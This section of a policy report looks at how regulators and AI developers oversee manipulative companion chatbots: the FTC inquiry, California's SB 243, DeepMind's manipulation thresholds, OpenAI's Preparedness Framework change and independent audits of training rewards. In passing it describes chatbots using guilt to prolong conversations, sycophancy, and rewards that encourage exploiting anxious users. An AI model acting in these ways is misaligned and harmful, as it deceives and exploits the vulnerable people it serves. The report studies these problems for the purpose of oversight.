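The most relevant federal inquiry began in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, generate replies, and develop and approve characters. It also asked how they measure, test and monitor negative effects, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* reports.

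A full answer to the question about making money from engagement could show whether a company rewarded longer conversations or chose characters because users found them hard to leave. But the FTC used a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it focused mainly on children and teenagers. The companies' answers don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the companies disclosed their training rewards or only described their policies.

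California has gone further in regulating companion chatbots, though not in requiring evidence about how companies train them. Senate Bill 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. According to National Law Review, the law mainly requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a bot, follow a safety protocol when users mention self-harm, and restrict what minors see.

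A companion app could follow all these rules and still use guilt to keep an adult talking. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law also excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't apply to the budgeting assistant. Annual reports become compulsory in July 2027.

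The right to sue may be the law's most useful feature for detecting manipulation. A person injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, as Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A lawsuit over a missing safety protocol could therefore reveal messages about why the company designed the chatbot as it did. But courts can keep such documents confidential, and the case may settle before anyone produces them.

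No court or regulator seems to have published records about a training reward that match what OpenAI and its employees disclosed about GPT-4o.

### Developers' thresholds and policies

Before releasing a model, Google DeepMind tests it for severe risks, including harmful manipulation. Its safety framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without safeguards. The manipulation threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially manipulate users in direct conversation, and that someone could misuse to cause harm on a severe scale. King calls this threshold exploratory.

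Google tested Gemini 3 against its own thresholds and judged it safe to release. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. It also reports that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic. DeepMind bases its manipulation tests on experiments in which Gemini 3 Pro changed many participants' views. Google can therefore find a model acceptable even when it has influenced a large share of the people in a study.

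A formal threshold obliges a company to measure manipulation regularly and gives outsiders something to question. However, Google's threshold concerns what someone could do by misusing a model, so it is a poor guide to whether the rewards Google uses in training encourage exploitation. A model that manipulated only 2% of its users might never come near the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles the most dangerous capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion doesn't. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its existing guidelines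 and usage restrictions.

There is a reasonable case for using rules for particular products instead of one threshold for a whole model, because persuasion often does its damage gradually and whether it is harmful depends on the product and the user. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but objects that society couldn't cope with the most extreme level in the old framework, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He also argues that a company should track such risks long before they become serious, which is the purpose of a preparedness framework.

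Mowshowitz is right about extreme persuasion, because stopping the measurements makes it harder to know how close the danger is. The change probably matters less than it seems for everyday exploitation, because a chatbot that frightened a few anxious customers into taking out loans would have fallen far short of the old framework's highest level. OpenAI's later promise to block launches over behavioural problems such as sycophancy is more relevant to such cases, provided the company keeps it even when an update is popular.

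OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025) and uses them in training, evaluation and governance. Outsiders can test the models against these rules, but publishing the rules doesn't prove that the models follow them. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

Anthropic also has written rules for its models, called Claude's constitution, which tell Claude not to manipulate people. The company has come closer than the other two companies to publishing a test of the reward itself, through the preference-model check by Sharma and colleagues. That check is more informative than a promise, although Anthropic chose which model to test.

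None of the three seems to have published what happened to vulnerable users under different versions of a chatbot. Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing, since full reward definitions could help competitors and detailed outcome data could expose users. These are weaker reasons for refusing to show the data to an independent auditor. An auditor could use the reward to score honest and manipulative replies, check the results from a holdout group, and publish the rates of harm without releasing the code or anyone's conversations.
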